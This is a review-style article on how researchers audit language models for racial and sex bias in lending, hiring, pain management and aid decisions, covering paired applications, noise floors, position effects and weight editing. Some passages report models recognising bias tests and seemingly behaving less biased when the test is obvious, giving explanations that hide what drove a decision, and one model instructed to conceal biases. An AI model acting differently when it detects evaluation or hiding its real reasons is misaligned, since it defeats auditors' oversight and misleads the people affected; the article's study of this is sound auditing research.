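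In another pair of loan applications, a janitor named Andre Thompson stated an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the income was inconsistent with his occupation, suggested possible fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan. Either explanation would satisfy a loan officer who read it alone. It is reasonable to question such a high income for a janitor, and only a comparison of the two applications shows that the model did so inconsistently.

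These results have several limitations. A language model wrote the paired applications, and although a quality check removed 42 per cent of the candidate features, some pairs probably still differed in more than the intended detail. The researchers list several versions of the same bias separately, so their total of 52 findings overstates the variety. For 17 of the 52, the 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero. This is less serious than it seems, because the researchers calculated the intervals as if the two versions of each application were unrelated samples, while their main test uses the pairing. All seven models are at least a year old.

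Under the 30 per cent rule, a model can get a cleaner result by mentioning race and dismissing it. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models did. For one feature related to race, it did so in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok would note a characteristic and add that it was irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count such a denial as citing the feature, so the system drops the feature from its list even if it affected the decision. The denial may mislead someone trying to detect bias more than silence would.

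Training a model to reason does not seem to eliminate unverbalized biases. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which its developer trained specifically to reason, with a similar model without this training. The two had the same number of unverbalized biases in loan decisions.

### Models that disavow stereotypes

An investigator could also ask a model directly what it thinks of women managers or Black applicants. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* that this works about as badly as it does with people. They began with GPT-4's excellent results on existing bias tests. For example, when a question gave too little information to choose between two people, the model correctly declined to choose 98 per cent of the time.

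They then adapted a psychological test, the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words with social groups. Reaction times mean little for a language model, so the researchers gave it a list of words and told it to put one of two labels beside each. In one run with the labels "black" and "white", GPT-4 gave "white" to all eight pleasant words, such as "marvelous", and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones. To score a run, one adds the shares of each list that fit the stereotype and subtracts 1. This run scores 1, the maximum, and random labelling would average 0. In another run, GPT-4 assigned five of seven humanities subjects to girls and five of seven sciences to boys, which gives

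5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43

Word-association results matter only if they correspond to decisions, so Bai and colleagues also asked the models to choose between people. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. It also tended to recommend applicants with Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arabic names for lower-status jobs and applicants with White names for higher-status ones. Across eight models, the researchers found biased decisions on 19 of 21 stereotypes, though the decisions were less biased than the word associations.

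The word test is open to some doubt, because "black" and "white" also have meanings unrelated to people, and psychologists have long disagreed about what the original test measures in humans. The result can also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on newer models, with and without reasoning, for 15 of the stereotypes. Reasoning cut the average score of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which does not reason by default. But reasoning made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3.

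Bai and colleagues found models steering Black applicants towards worse jobs, but two other studies, by Karvonen and Marks and by Arcuschin and colleagues, found models favouring them. The studies used different models and asked different questions. Bai and colleagues had the model divide two jobs between two people, while the others asked for a yes or no on one applicant. Both findings can be right. If they are, a model has no single level of racial bias for an inspector to look up, and a test shows only how it behaves on one kind of question with one set of instructions.

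### What access to the weights adds

Everything described so far requires only the ability to send a model text and read the reply. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the billions of numerical values that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model privately and record the internal values it calculates as it processes each word. Developers that publish weights are not necessarily open about anything else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released theirs but averaged only 30 out of 100 in the index by Wan and colleagues.

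Karvonen and Marks used such access to reduce bias in four open models. At each stage of processing, a model represents a word as a long list of numbers, which one can think of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers ran the model on invented scenarios about Black and White people, averaged the points for each group, and took the line from one average to the other as the direction that represents race. They then altered the model so that every point sits halfway along that line. If v is the original point, u the direction (scaled to length 1) and b the halfway position, the new point is

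v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u is how far along the line the point lies. For example, if the average is 4 for one group and 10 for the other, b is 7. A résumé that lands at 9.5 moves to 7, and nothing else about it changes. The researchers did the same for sex.

The change reduced gaps of up to 11 points to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. It had little effect on general ability. On a standard test of knowledge, three of the models lost about a point or less, and the fourth lost 3.7 points.

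Neutralising the race direction is mainly a way to repair a model, but it also helped to identify a cause of bias. In one experiment, Karvonen and Marks removed the candidates' names and instead made each candidate a member of the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. An investigator limited to queries could not refute an employer who said the models were responding to something else about the colleges. But the preference shrank when Karvonen and Marks neutralised the race direction, which they had found using texts that did not concern these colleges. That is good evidence that the models were reacting to race, though they acknowledge that it does not rule out every other explanation.

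Someone using this method to find bias has to suspect race before looking for its direction, and the study covered only the categories Black, White, male and female. Outsiders also can't use the method on most of the leading commercial models, because their developers keep the weights private.

The table compares what an investigator can do with each kind of access, and the nearest equivalent for a human recruiter.

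| Access to | Who usually has it | What it allows | Equivalent for a recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Anyone, for a public model | Changing one detail and resubmitting | Sending test applications, but not twice to the same person |
| Instructions, settings and logs | The operator or its vendor | Recreating real decisions and comparing groups | Personnel files and interview notes |
| Weights | The developer, or anyone if it publishes them | Keeping an exact copy, and testing causes by editing the model | None |
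| Training data and checkpoints | The developer | Tracing where and when a bias arose | None |

Marin-Llobet and colleagues write that nearly all the research they review came from outsiders who had no access to model internals, training data or deployment settings. Their complaint is fair, but the research also shows how much bias outsiders can find with queries alone. Deeper access seems to matter more for explaining and repairing a bias than for noticing it. The exception is access to the operator's instructions, which matters for noticing bias too, because a paragraph about company culture in those instructions can make a 9-point gap appear or vanish.

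### Recruiters' explanations

People's explanations are unreliable too. Kleinberg and colleagues cite *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) to support the point that people may not know how or why they choose, perhaps least of all when they think they do. People often construct their reasons afterwards. The bystanders who insisted that other people's presence had not affected them did much the same as a model that rejects a janitor for his suspicious income.

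Researchers can at least measure the problem in a model. Arcuschin and colleagues could calculate that religion came up in 12.4 per cent of the flipped decisions because they could see which decisions flipped. Nobody can calculate that figure for a loan officer, who can't judge the same application twice with a fresh mind.

Lawyers can question a loan officer under oath, and a model can be questioned too. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) gave ChatGPT a word list like those of Bai and colleagues, and it assigned every word about home to Sara and every word about careers to John. When Hills asked "could you be wrong?", it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes, and he got similar answers each time he repeated the exercise. Many witnesses would be less forthcoming, but the stereotype was already plain in the list, and a model that readily criticises its own answers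 might also report bias in a fair decision. The janitor's case would be a harder test, because the reply to a single application contains no sign of the stereotype.

Researchers could test how much the missing access matters by training biases into several current models and giving them to separate teams. Some teams would only be able to query the models, some would also see the stated reasoning, and some would have the weights and training data. Arcuschin and colleagues have run a small version of the query-only test. They instructed one model to favour or penalise certain features and to hide that it was doing so, and their system caught 34 of the 40 hidden biases using only the model's replies. Biases that come from training may be harder to find. If the teams with full access found many more biases than the other teams, private weights and data would be a serious obstacle to detection.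 If they found about the same number, regulators could concentrate on getting the operator's instructions and keeping old models available.

Comparing models with people requires a different experiment. Several hundred recruiters could each judge one copy of the same application, with the name chosen at random, and write down their reasons. If those who saw a Black-sounding name complained more often about limited experience, and hardly any mentioned the name, researchers would know how much recruiters' explanations leave out, though not which recruiters were biased. The researchers could then give a model the same application to see whether its explanations leave out more.

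## Whether matched test applications work on models

People who test employers for bias with matched applications have to vary the applications to avoid suspicion, and then need many of them to average out the differences. A language model that handles each request separately keeps no record of the previous one, so a tester can send it the same application twice, changing only the name.

Testing a model is also cheap. For *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) collected 58,080 answers from 17 models over three days in November. They ran some of the models on their own workstation, and the companies hosting the others charged them $14.68 in total. The dispute is over what such answers measure.

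### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs each

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models that eight developers released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, from firms resembling those in Kline and colleagues' experiment, and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers told each model that it was an HR manager and asked it to answer yes or no to interviewing each candidate by telephone.

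The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, treated both candidates alike in 94 per cent of the pairs. In 953 pairs it said yes only to the White name, and in 443 it said yes only to the Black name. The pairs with matching decisions cancel out, so the gap between the two interview rates is

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 0.0212

or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could produce such a gap. It ignores the pairs with matching decisions and asks whether the others split more unevenly than coin tosses would. If b and c are the two counts, the statistic is

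(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = (510 − 1)² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

where subtracting 1 is a small correction for working with whole numbers. If names made no difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time, so 186 rules out chance for practical purposes.

The table gives the same calculation for four of the later models. A positive gap favours White names.

| Model | Released | Yes only to the White name | Yes only to the Black name | Gap in points | McNemar's statistic |
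|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 143 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 0.6 |

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, and four showed no detectable gap. The other two, including Gemini-2.5-flash, favoured Black names by so little that the result is no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The panel has only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about when or why the direction changed. But *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* found much the same direction across 29 models.

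These gaps are small by the usual legal measure, the impact ratio. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91 per cent of all candidates, so its ratio was about 0.98, and even Llama-3.1-8B had a ratio of about 0.93. A good result on race is also weak evidence of a good result on sex. Claude 3 Haiku had no clear racial gap but favoured women by 5.80 points, the largest gap in the study.

Using identical applications makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose a tester wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 2.1 points, the size Kline and colleagues found among employers. If she sends unmatched applications and employers reply to about a quarter of them, a standard calculation gives roughly 6,500 applications per group, or 13,000 in all. With a model that changes its decision in 6 per cent of matched pairs, as GPT-3.5-turbo did, she needs only about 1,000 pairs. (Kline and colleagues sent several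 applications to each job, which would lower the first figure somewhat.)

### Names, dialects and labels

Gao and colleagues signalled race only by name, but a model might respond differently if a prompt states race explicitly or suggests it through writing style. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) describes early evidence of this from Hofmann, Kalluri and others, who reported in 2024 that language models expressed positive attitudes towards African Americans when asked about them directly, but highly negative ones when only the dialect of a text indicated the speaker's race. Training on people's ratings of the answers seemed to widen the difference.

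Those models are now old, but cues still matter in newer ones. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) started with 501 questions that people might ask a chatbot about symptoms, salaries and legal rights. The right answer never depended on the user's race or sex. They signalled race in four ways: a first name, an explicit statement such as "User is a Black male", earlier conversations by real users of that race, and African American dialect. They expanded the questions into 14.8 million prompts and sent them to GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models.

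In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least one cue suggested that Black users got a higher figure or more yeses than White users, while another clearly suggested the opposite. The direction also reversed between cues in eight of the nine combinations for sex. A tester who relied on a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues in 32 per cent of cases for race and 23 per cent for sex. The majority could also be wrong, so these percentages measure inconsistency rather than error.

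One explanation is that models often fail to register a name as a sign of race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it answered "Black" for 99 per cent of the explicit statements but for only 9 to 36 per cent of the Black names, depending on which list the names came from. Llama-3.1 8B did so for 5 to 11 per cent of them. A test by name can therefore find no bias simply because the model missed the cue. (These were first names only, while Gao and colleagues used surnames as well.)

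A third model, OLMo 2, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of the other two models. Dialect also differs from standard English in grammar and vocabulary, and those differences may have affected its answers. People who write in the dialect get different answers either way, but a tester can't tell whether race is the reason. The standard English version also had no matching sign that the writer was White, so the comparison was uneven.

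Removing the name from a résumé does not necessarily hide the applicant's ethnic background. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, without names and with identical language skills. They put the signs of ethnic background in a section on community work and interests. Nine open models identified the intended background 76 per cent of the time on average. When the signs were faintest, the rate ranged from 9 to 69 per cent across models. But when the models scored the same résumés for suitability out of 100, any shared difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points. A model can evidently recognise a group without treating it differently. The reverse is also possible, since OLMo 2 treated dialect speakers differently even though it did not recognise them as Black.

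Testers should use several cues and report the results for each one separately. An employer whose model only reads typed forms has less reason to test the effect of dialect than one whose applicants chat with the model.

### When a model disagrees with itself

A model that accepts Greg's application and rejects Jamal's might also have rejected Greg's on a second try. Most models generate their words partly at random, so testers need to know how often a model's answer changes when the same request is repeated, a rate called the noise floor.

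Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often models acting as hospital doctors made different decisions when given the same case again. The models worked through 16 invented cases step by step, from judging urgency to prescribing drugs. The researchers ran each case repeatedly and compared the runs in pairs. Their main model made a different decision in 8.7 per cent of the comparisons. The rate was 2.2 per cent for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9 per cent for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no written criteria. Across six models the overall rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent, and neither the developer nor the published size of the model predicted it.

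It is tempting to conclude that a model is fair if changing the name alters its answer no more often than repeating the request does. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this is a mistake. Let p be the chance of a yes under one name and q the chance under the other. The chance that the two answers differ is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)²

The part in square brackets adds the noise floors for the two names, so the right-hand side is the average floor plus the square of the bias. Because the bias is squared, a modest bias barely raises the rate at which the answers differ. If an applicant's chance of an interview is 50 per cent under one name and 60 per cent under the other, the average floor is 49 per cent and the answers differ 50 per cent of the time, so a disadvantage of 10 percentage points raises the rate by only one point.

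The direction of the changes is much more informative. In 1,000 such pairs, about 300 changes would favour the second name and 200 the first, giving a McNemar's statistic of 19.6, far above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84. Noise alone would split the 500 changes about evenly, so McNemar's test remains valid on a noisy model, even with a single answer per application.

Young and Matthews applied both checks to cases of patients in pain. Changing the patient's race or sex altered the answers about as often as repeating the same question did, with a median excess of half a percentage point. On a yes-or-no question, an excess that small could still be consistent with a 7-point shift in each patient's chance of a yes, since 0.07² is about 0.005. The average differences between groups are therefore more useful evidence. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction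 for the number of tests. Six were significant under a weaker correction applied within each model, and all six favoured Black patients.

Setting a model's temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness in its answers. Gao and colleagues did this and assumed each decision was repeatable. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that this setting made decisions repeatable for three of the four models they ran on their own computer. But a model hosted by an outside company still gave inconsistent decisions in 22 of 960 comparisons. Hosts process many requests together, and different groupings can cause tiny numerical differences that occasionally change a decision.

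Gao and colleagues used hosted models and did not measure how often the models' decisions change when the same request is repeated, so some of the changed decisions in their table may have had nothing to do with the name. Their overall gaps are still sound, because random changes don't favour either group. The result for GPT-5.4-mini is harder to interpret. Its decision changed in 1,775 pairs, but the changes favoured each group almost equally often. They could be random, or they could be real biases that cancel out, for instance if the model prefers White names for some jobs and Black names for others. Repeating the requests would show which.

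Repetition also makes it possible to test for bias in a single application, which can't be done with a recruiter. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found no significant overall effect of Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes on four models' scores. Yet one model scored a résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Of the two surnames, only Nadar is in the disadvantaged category. The researchers picked this example after seeing the results, and they found gaps in the other direction too, so it may be noise. Anyone with the model could find out by submitting each version 100 times and comparing the results. For a yes-or-no decision, if the name had no effect, a gap as large as 70 yeses to 50 would occur fewer than five times in 1,000.

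Even then, the tester would have shown an effect of those two names, but not yet of the groups they belong to. Young and Matthews used two White male names for comparison. One model, gemma3 12B, rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher on average than Greg Baker's, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. A test that used only Greg Baker's name for comparison would have suggested a small bias against White men.

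### Ratings, rankings and ties

Employers can ask a model to score applicants one at a time, accept or reject each one, or rank them against each other. Lukk argues that this choice helps explain why studies of the same models contradict one another. For example, Nghiem and others (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B chose female names more often when selecting among candidates but gave women lower salaries when setting pay for one person at a time.

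Lukk wrote 600 appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, modelled on real crowdfunding campaigns, and gave them to 14 models. The models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some of the same groups when ranking appeals side by side. Both effects were small compared with the effect of the claimant's story. A claimant who had lost a job through no fault of her own did much better than one who had lost it through drinking, and this gap was often about ten times as large as the racial gap.

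Comparing candidates side by side can make a model look biased if the tester forbids ties. When two applications are identical apart from the name, the correct answer is a tie, so a forced choice must rest on something else. Chen and Xiao found that models chose mainly by the order of the résumés, usually picking whichever came first. Under forced choice, minority candidates had an apparent impact ratio of 0.39 against Anglo candidates, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared one at least 94 per cent of the time, and the apparent bias disappeared.

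The order in which résumés are presented affects a model's choice even when one candidate is better qualified. Roy and colleagues gave four models pairs of résumés, one of which had more of the qualifications the job required. All four picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Two of them picked the weaker résumé more often than the stronger one when the weaker one came second. Since some models favour the first position and others the last, a tester cannot correct for order with a fixed adjustment. She has to present every set in different orders and average the results.

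Position bias doesn't average out when an employer gives a model applicants in the order they applied. The bias isn't discrimination in itself, but position would become a proxy for group membership if one group tended to apply later.

### Tests that models recognise

Lukk also found that bias seemed to grow when the test was less obvious. When models divided $10,000 among several claimants, the racial gap averaged $36 if the appeals differed only in the names and $121 if the stories differed too. One explanation is that models detect a bias test and respond with less bias, as a recruiter might.

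Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether these results carry over to hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models (Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra). For each field, they paired each of 12 profiles with 40 names. The models rated the profiles from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in sets of four, with ties allowed. They specified 36 comparisons between groups before collecting any data.

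None of the 36 remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the reversal between rating and ranking did not appear. Being first in the list gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or sex. The confidence interval for the difference includes zero, so the data don't establish that position matters more.

In some of the study's sets, the four profiles were identical except for names suggesting different races. In others, the names all suggested the same group, and the profiles differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models tied the candidates in every set of both kinds, but never in sets where the profiles varied in quality. The ties were therefore not a way of hiding a racial preference in particular, since they also occurred when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed.

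In a fresh session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models their earlier requests and asked what each was for. Without any hints, the models described 89 per cent of the sets that differed only by race as tests of fairness or bias. They described the same share of the hobby sets that way, so they were probably responding to the near-identical profiles rather than to race. The figure fell to 2 per cent when the profiles varied in quality, and to zero for single profiles. These figures may be too low, because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

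Another way of asking produced false positives. When the question offered "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as one of five possible answers, the models chose it for 70 per cent of the disguised racial tests, but also for 74 per cent of similar sets that contained no racial difference. Including that answer in the list had prompted the models to choose it.

Recognition therefore ruins one kind of test, in which several nearly identical candidates appear side by side. Testers can avoid recognition by showing one application at a time, as Gao and colleagues did, or by varying the applications, as Kline and colleagues did for employers. Testers who vary the applications lose the exact match that made tests on models so sensitive, and have to balance the differences across many sets.

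### Small gaps and null results

Gao and colleagues found that most recent models slightly favour Black names, while Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable effect. Both can be right.

Only one model, Qwen3.5-397B, appears in both studies. Gao and colleagues measured an advantage of 1.04 points for Black names in Qwen's interview decisions. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, Qwen's ratings also favoured Black names, but by 0.03 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. Four of the five models favoured Black names in their ratings. The average advantage was 0.047 points on the five-point scale, about half of what Lukk had reported for charitable aid. The confidence interval only just excluded zero, and the result was not significant after correction.

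The results of a matched test also depend on whether the model gives a rating or a yes-or-no decision. A rating can move slightly without changing anyone's outcome, while a yes-or-no decision changes only for applicants near the borderline.

Vohra and Ravikiran's narrow interval for the racial gap in interview decisions is good evidence about the 12 hiring profiles they tested, but weaker evidence about hiring in general. They put the average gap at 0.2 percentage points, with an interval running from 0.5 points in one direction to 0.2 in the other, which seems to exclude most of the gaps Gao and colleagues found. However, they repeated the same 12 profiles under 40 names each, whereas Gao and colleagues used 24,024 pairs spread over thousands of jobs. In the larger study, changing the name altered Qwen3.5-397B's decision in about 1 pair in 18. A set of 12 profiles might contain one such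 borderline applicant or none, and testing more names cannot make up for missing borderline cases.

If this explanation is right, current models slightly favor Black names, which affects a few borderline applicants. That would matter to an employer screening a million people. With two groups of equal size, a gap of one percentage point in interview rates means about 5,000 fewer interviews for one group. An audit with a dozen profiles would probably miss a gap that small.

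### What a null result leaves open

A test that finds no bias is informative only if it could have detected some. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial gaps between groups to their emergency-medicine rankings. They measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero. Their much larger run of hiring rankings was precise enough to rule out a penalty for Black names as large as the largest penalty Lukk had found for any group. They could not rule out a penalty of that size for Black names in lending or medicine.

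Young and Matthews also report how large a bias their data can rule out. Using 50 cases written by clinicians, they compared pain ratings on a ten-point scale and could rule out a true difference of a quarter of a point in all but one of 238 comparisons. But in 68 of the 238 comparisons of how often a model offered opioids, they could not rule out a gap of 5 percentage points.

Some questions leave no room for bias to appear. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models repeated it every time. Their answers were therefore equal across patients but gave no information about bias, so the researchers removed the rating. Nine of the 17 model configurations they tested on the clinicians' cases offered opioids to the White male patient at least 95 per cent of the time, which left little room to favour him further. A model that recommends everybody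 for an interview will also pass a paired test, even if it would discriminate when places were limited.

Other tests still find bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) stated candidates' race or sex explicitly and varied the job advertisement. Each of its 20 pairs of advertisements had the same job title, but one promised equal opportunity and the other asked for things like "seamless cultural fit". The second kind sharply lowered the scores of non-White candidates. This shows that a model can pass with one advertisement and fail with another, though the result may not apply to the leading models, because the six tested were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

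A good result also applies only to the model version and settings tested. OpenAI's models went from favouring White names by 2.12 points in 2023 to favouring Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and then to no clear preference in 2026. An employer's audit of the 2023 model would not have shown how the later ones behaved. When Young and Matthews had gpt-oss 120B reason at greater length, it recommended the high opioid dose 16 to 19 percentage points less often. The change affected patients of every group, but a stricter model has different borderline cases, and those are where bias shows. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), an audit of a commercial screening model on 572 CVs, states that its results do not certify any model as fair and recommends testing again after every update.

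### Which of these problems are new

Most of these difficulties also affect tests of people, and some are worse in those tests. A recruiter may overlook a name or take it as a sign of class, and testers can't ask thousands of recruiters what race each name suggested when they made the decision. Recruiters are also inconsistent, and nobody can measure their noise floor. Researchers who run experiments on employers deal with this noise as they would with McNemar's test, by checking whether the differences consistently favor one group across many decisions.

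The order of applications probably affects recruiters too, since a good candidate may look worse after an outstanding one. Testers have little control over what a recruiter reads before or after the invented application. A recruiter who recognises a test can also tell her colleagues, which could spoil the rest of the experiment.

Two problems are more serious for models than for human recruiters. First, someone testing a model has to choose its instructions, settings and answer format, whereas an employer that receives an invented application follows its own procedure. Chen and Xiao showed that the tester's choices alone can produce an impact ratio of 0.39. Second, a model can change completely overnight, whereas a firm's recruiters leave one by one, so a test of the recruiters' behaviour is likely to go out of date more slowly.

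Even so, a tester with access to the right model can detect smaller biases than she could in human recruiters. She can also repeat any decision and, unlike with a recruiter, plant a bias of known size to check whether her method finds it.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle the disagreement over recent models. Researchers could run Vohra and Ravikiran's five models on Gao and colleagues' 24,024 pairs, asking for both a rating and a yes-or-no decision on each candidate, and repeat some requests to measure how much the answers vary by chance. They could indicate race by name in one run and state it explicitly in another, and add an artificial racial gap of one percentage point to some of the data. If the analysis detected the artificial gap and found no other, the null results would be much more convincing. If a preference for Black names appeared in the decisions on borderline candidates,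 the 12 profiles were too few. If names and explicit statements produced opposite results even at this scale, testers would have to stop reporting a model's racial bias as a single number.

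## Whether a test result holds in real use

Kline and colleagues' experiment on large American firms recorded real decisions, but most tests of language models do not. An employer that rents a model may ask it a different question from the tester's, pass its answer to a recruiter, and receive applications quite unlike those invented for the test. An accurate test of the model can therefore give a wrong picture of bias in the employer's hiring.

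### Equally good summaries, unequal interviews

An employer may use a model only to write a short summary of each résumé, which a hiring manager reads before deciding whom to interview. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) simulated this arrangement in one of the four case studies in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*. They had GPT-4o write 250 résumés for social workers in New York, then made four copies of each, with a White, a Black, an Asian and a Hispanic name. Five small open models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, summarised all 1,000.

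The researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE, a standard measure of how much of a reference summary's wording a new summary reproduces. The reference summaries came from a much larger model, Llama-3-70B. Each model's average scores for the four groups differed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an auditor checking for equal quality would have passed all five models. Llama-2-7B had the highest average, and a company might well have chosen it for that reason.

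Zollo and colleagues then used Llama-3-70B to simulate a hiring manager's decisions. It rated each summary from 1 to 10, and a 9 or a 10 meant an interview. Using Llama-2-7B's summaries, it selected White candidates for interviews about 5 percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic candidates with the same résumés. With Gemma-2-2B's summaries, the largest gap between groups was less than 2 points.

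The simulated manager could see the names too, so the bias might have come from the manager instead of the summaries. To check, the researchers had Llama-2-7B summarise the résumés without names and added the names afterwards. The gap between the most and least successful groups fell from 5.2 points to 2, which suggests that most of the gap came from the summaries.

A pair of summaries by another of the models, Qwen-2, shows how this can happen. Given the same résumé under two names, it wrote 1,009 characters about John Harris, calling him "dedicated and compassionate", and 733 about Diego Hernandez, calling him only "dedicated". Harris got an interview and Hernandez did not, even though Hernandez's summary had the higher ROUGE score. Zollo and colleagues compared the length and tone of the summaries and counted words such as "compassionate". The models with larger interview gaps also did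 worse on these checks.

Zollo and colleagues say they meant the simulation as an illustration, and the sample is too small to support much more than that. With 250 résumés per group and an interview rate of about 37 per cent, chance alone would produce a gap of about 6 points between the highest and lowest of four groups if every decision were independent. Using the same résumés for each group makes the expected gap smaller, but not zero, because both models included a random element. The 5.2-point gap is therefore weak evidence that Llama-2-7B is biased. The criticism of ROUGE doesn't depend on that gap, because ROUGE measures shared wording and is not designed to detect that one summary is warmer than another.

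### Different questions, conversations and settings

The other three case studies concern offensive text and images, which have little to do with hiring decisions. They are relevant because in each one the researchers changed one detail of a test and got a different result.

Developers often look for offensive output by red teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke a model into misbehaving. Zollo and colleagues had seven models each write 1,000 hostile questions about an unnamed group. They then inserted "women" as the group, sent the questions to four small chatbots, and used software to count the toxic replies. Llama3-8B looked the most biased of the four chatbots across all seven sets of questions combined, but the least biased on the set that Mistral-7B had written. A developer who used only Mistral-7B's questions would therefore have picked the chatbot that looked most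 biased overall.

The researchers next put hostile questions about gay people at the end of a conversation, after one, three or five ordinary exchanges about school mathematics or health. Gemma-2-2B looked more biased than the larger Gemma-2-9B when the hostile question came alone, but less biased after the ordinary exchanges. An employer that interviews applicants by chatbot therefore can't assume that results from single-question tests will hold in its interviews.

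Users can also change a model's settings. Zollo and colleagues asked the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 for pictures of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic women at different values of its guidance scale, a setting that affects how novel the images are. Software that detects sexual content gave similar scores to the pictures of all four groups when the scale was set to 3. At settings of 7 and above, it scored the pictures of Hispanic women much higher, while the scores for the other groups hardly changed.

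The language models in these comparisons all had 9 billion parameters or fewer and are now old, so the rankings of current models may be steadier. But a company can still choose among tests and keep testing until it gets a clean result, perhaps without realising it. Zollo and colleagues call this "d-hacking", short for discrimination hacking. The firms in Kline and colleagues' experiment could not do this because they did not know about the test.

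### Four million real applications

Records of real decisions avoid the problem of choosing a realistic test. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applications went through one vendor, pymetrics, between December 2018 and December 2022.

The vendor's tools were predictors trained on gameplay, not language models. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a predictor to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The predictor then recommended 58 per cent of applicants on average. Bommasani and colleagues treat the rest as rejections because a position attracted 2,404 applications on average,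 too many for anyone to read them all. They could not see whom the employers finally hired.

There was reason to expect a good result, because the vendor tried to remove disparities from every predictor before using it. Outside researchers confirmed this for seven of the predictors in a study the vendor funded. The vendor's own analysis of results across all positions had found nothing that would attract legal scrutiny, and Bommasani and colleagues got the same answer when they pooled the positions. The predictors recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic, 53.3 per cent of Asian and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was therefore 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold.

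The researchers then examined each position separately. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correction for the number of positions. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.6 per cent) had adverse impact against them. The figure for Asian applicants was 47 of 883 (5.3 per cent).

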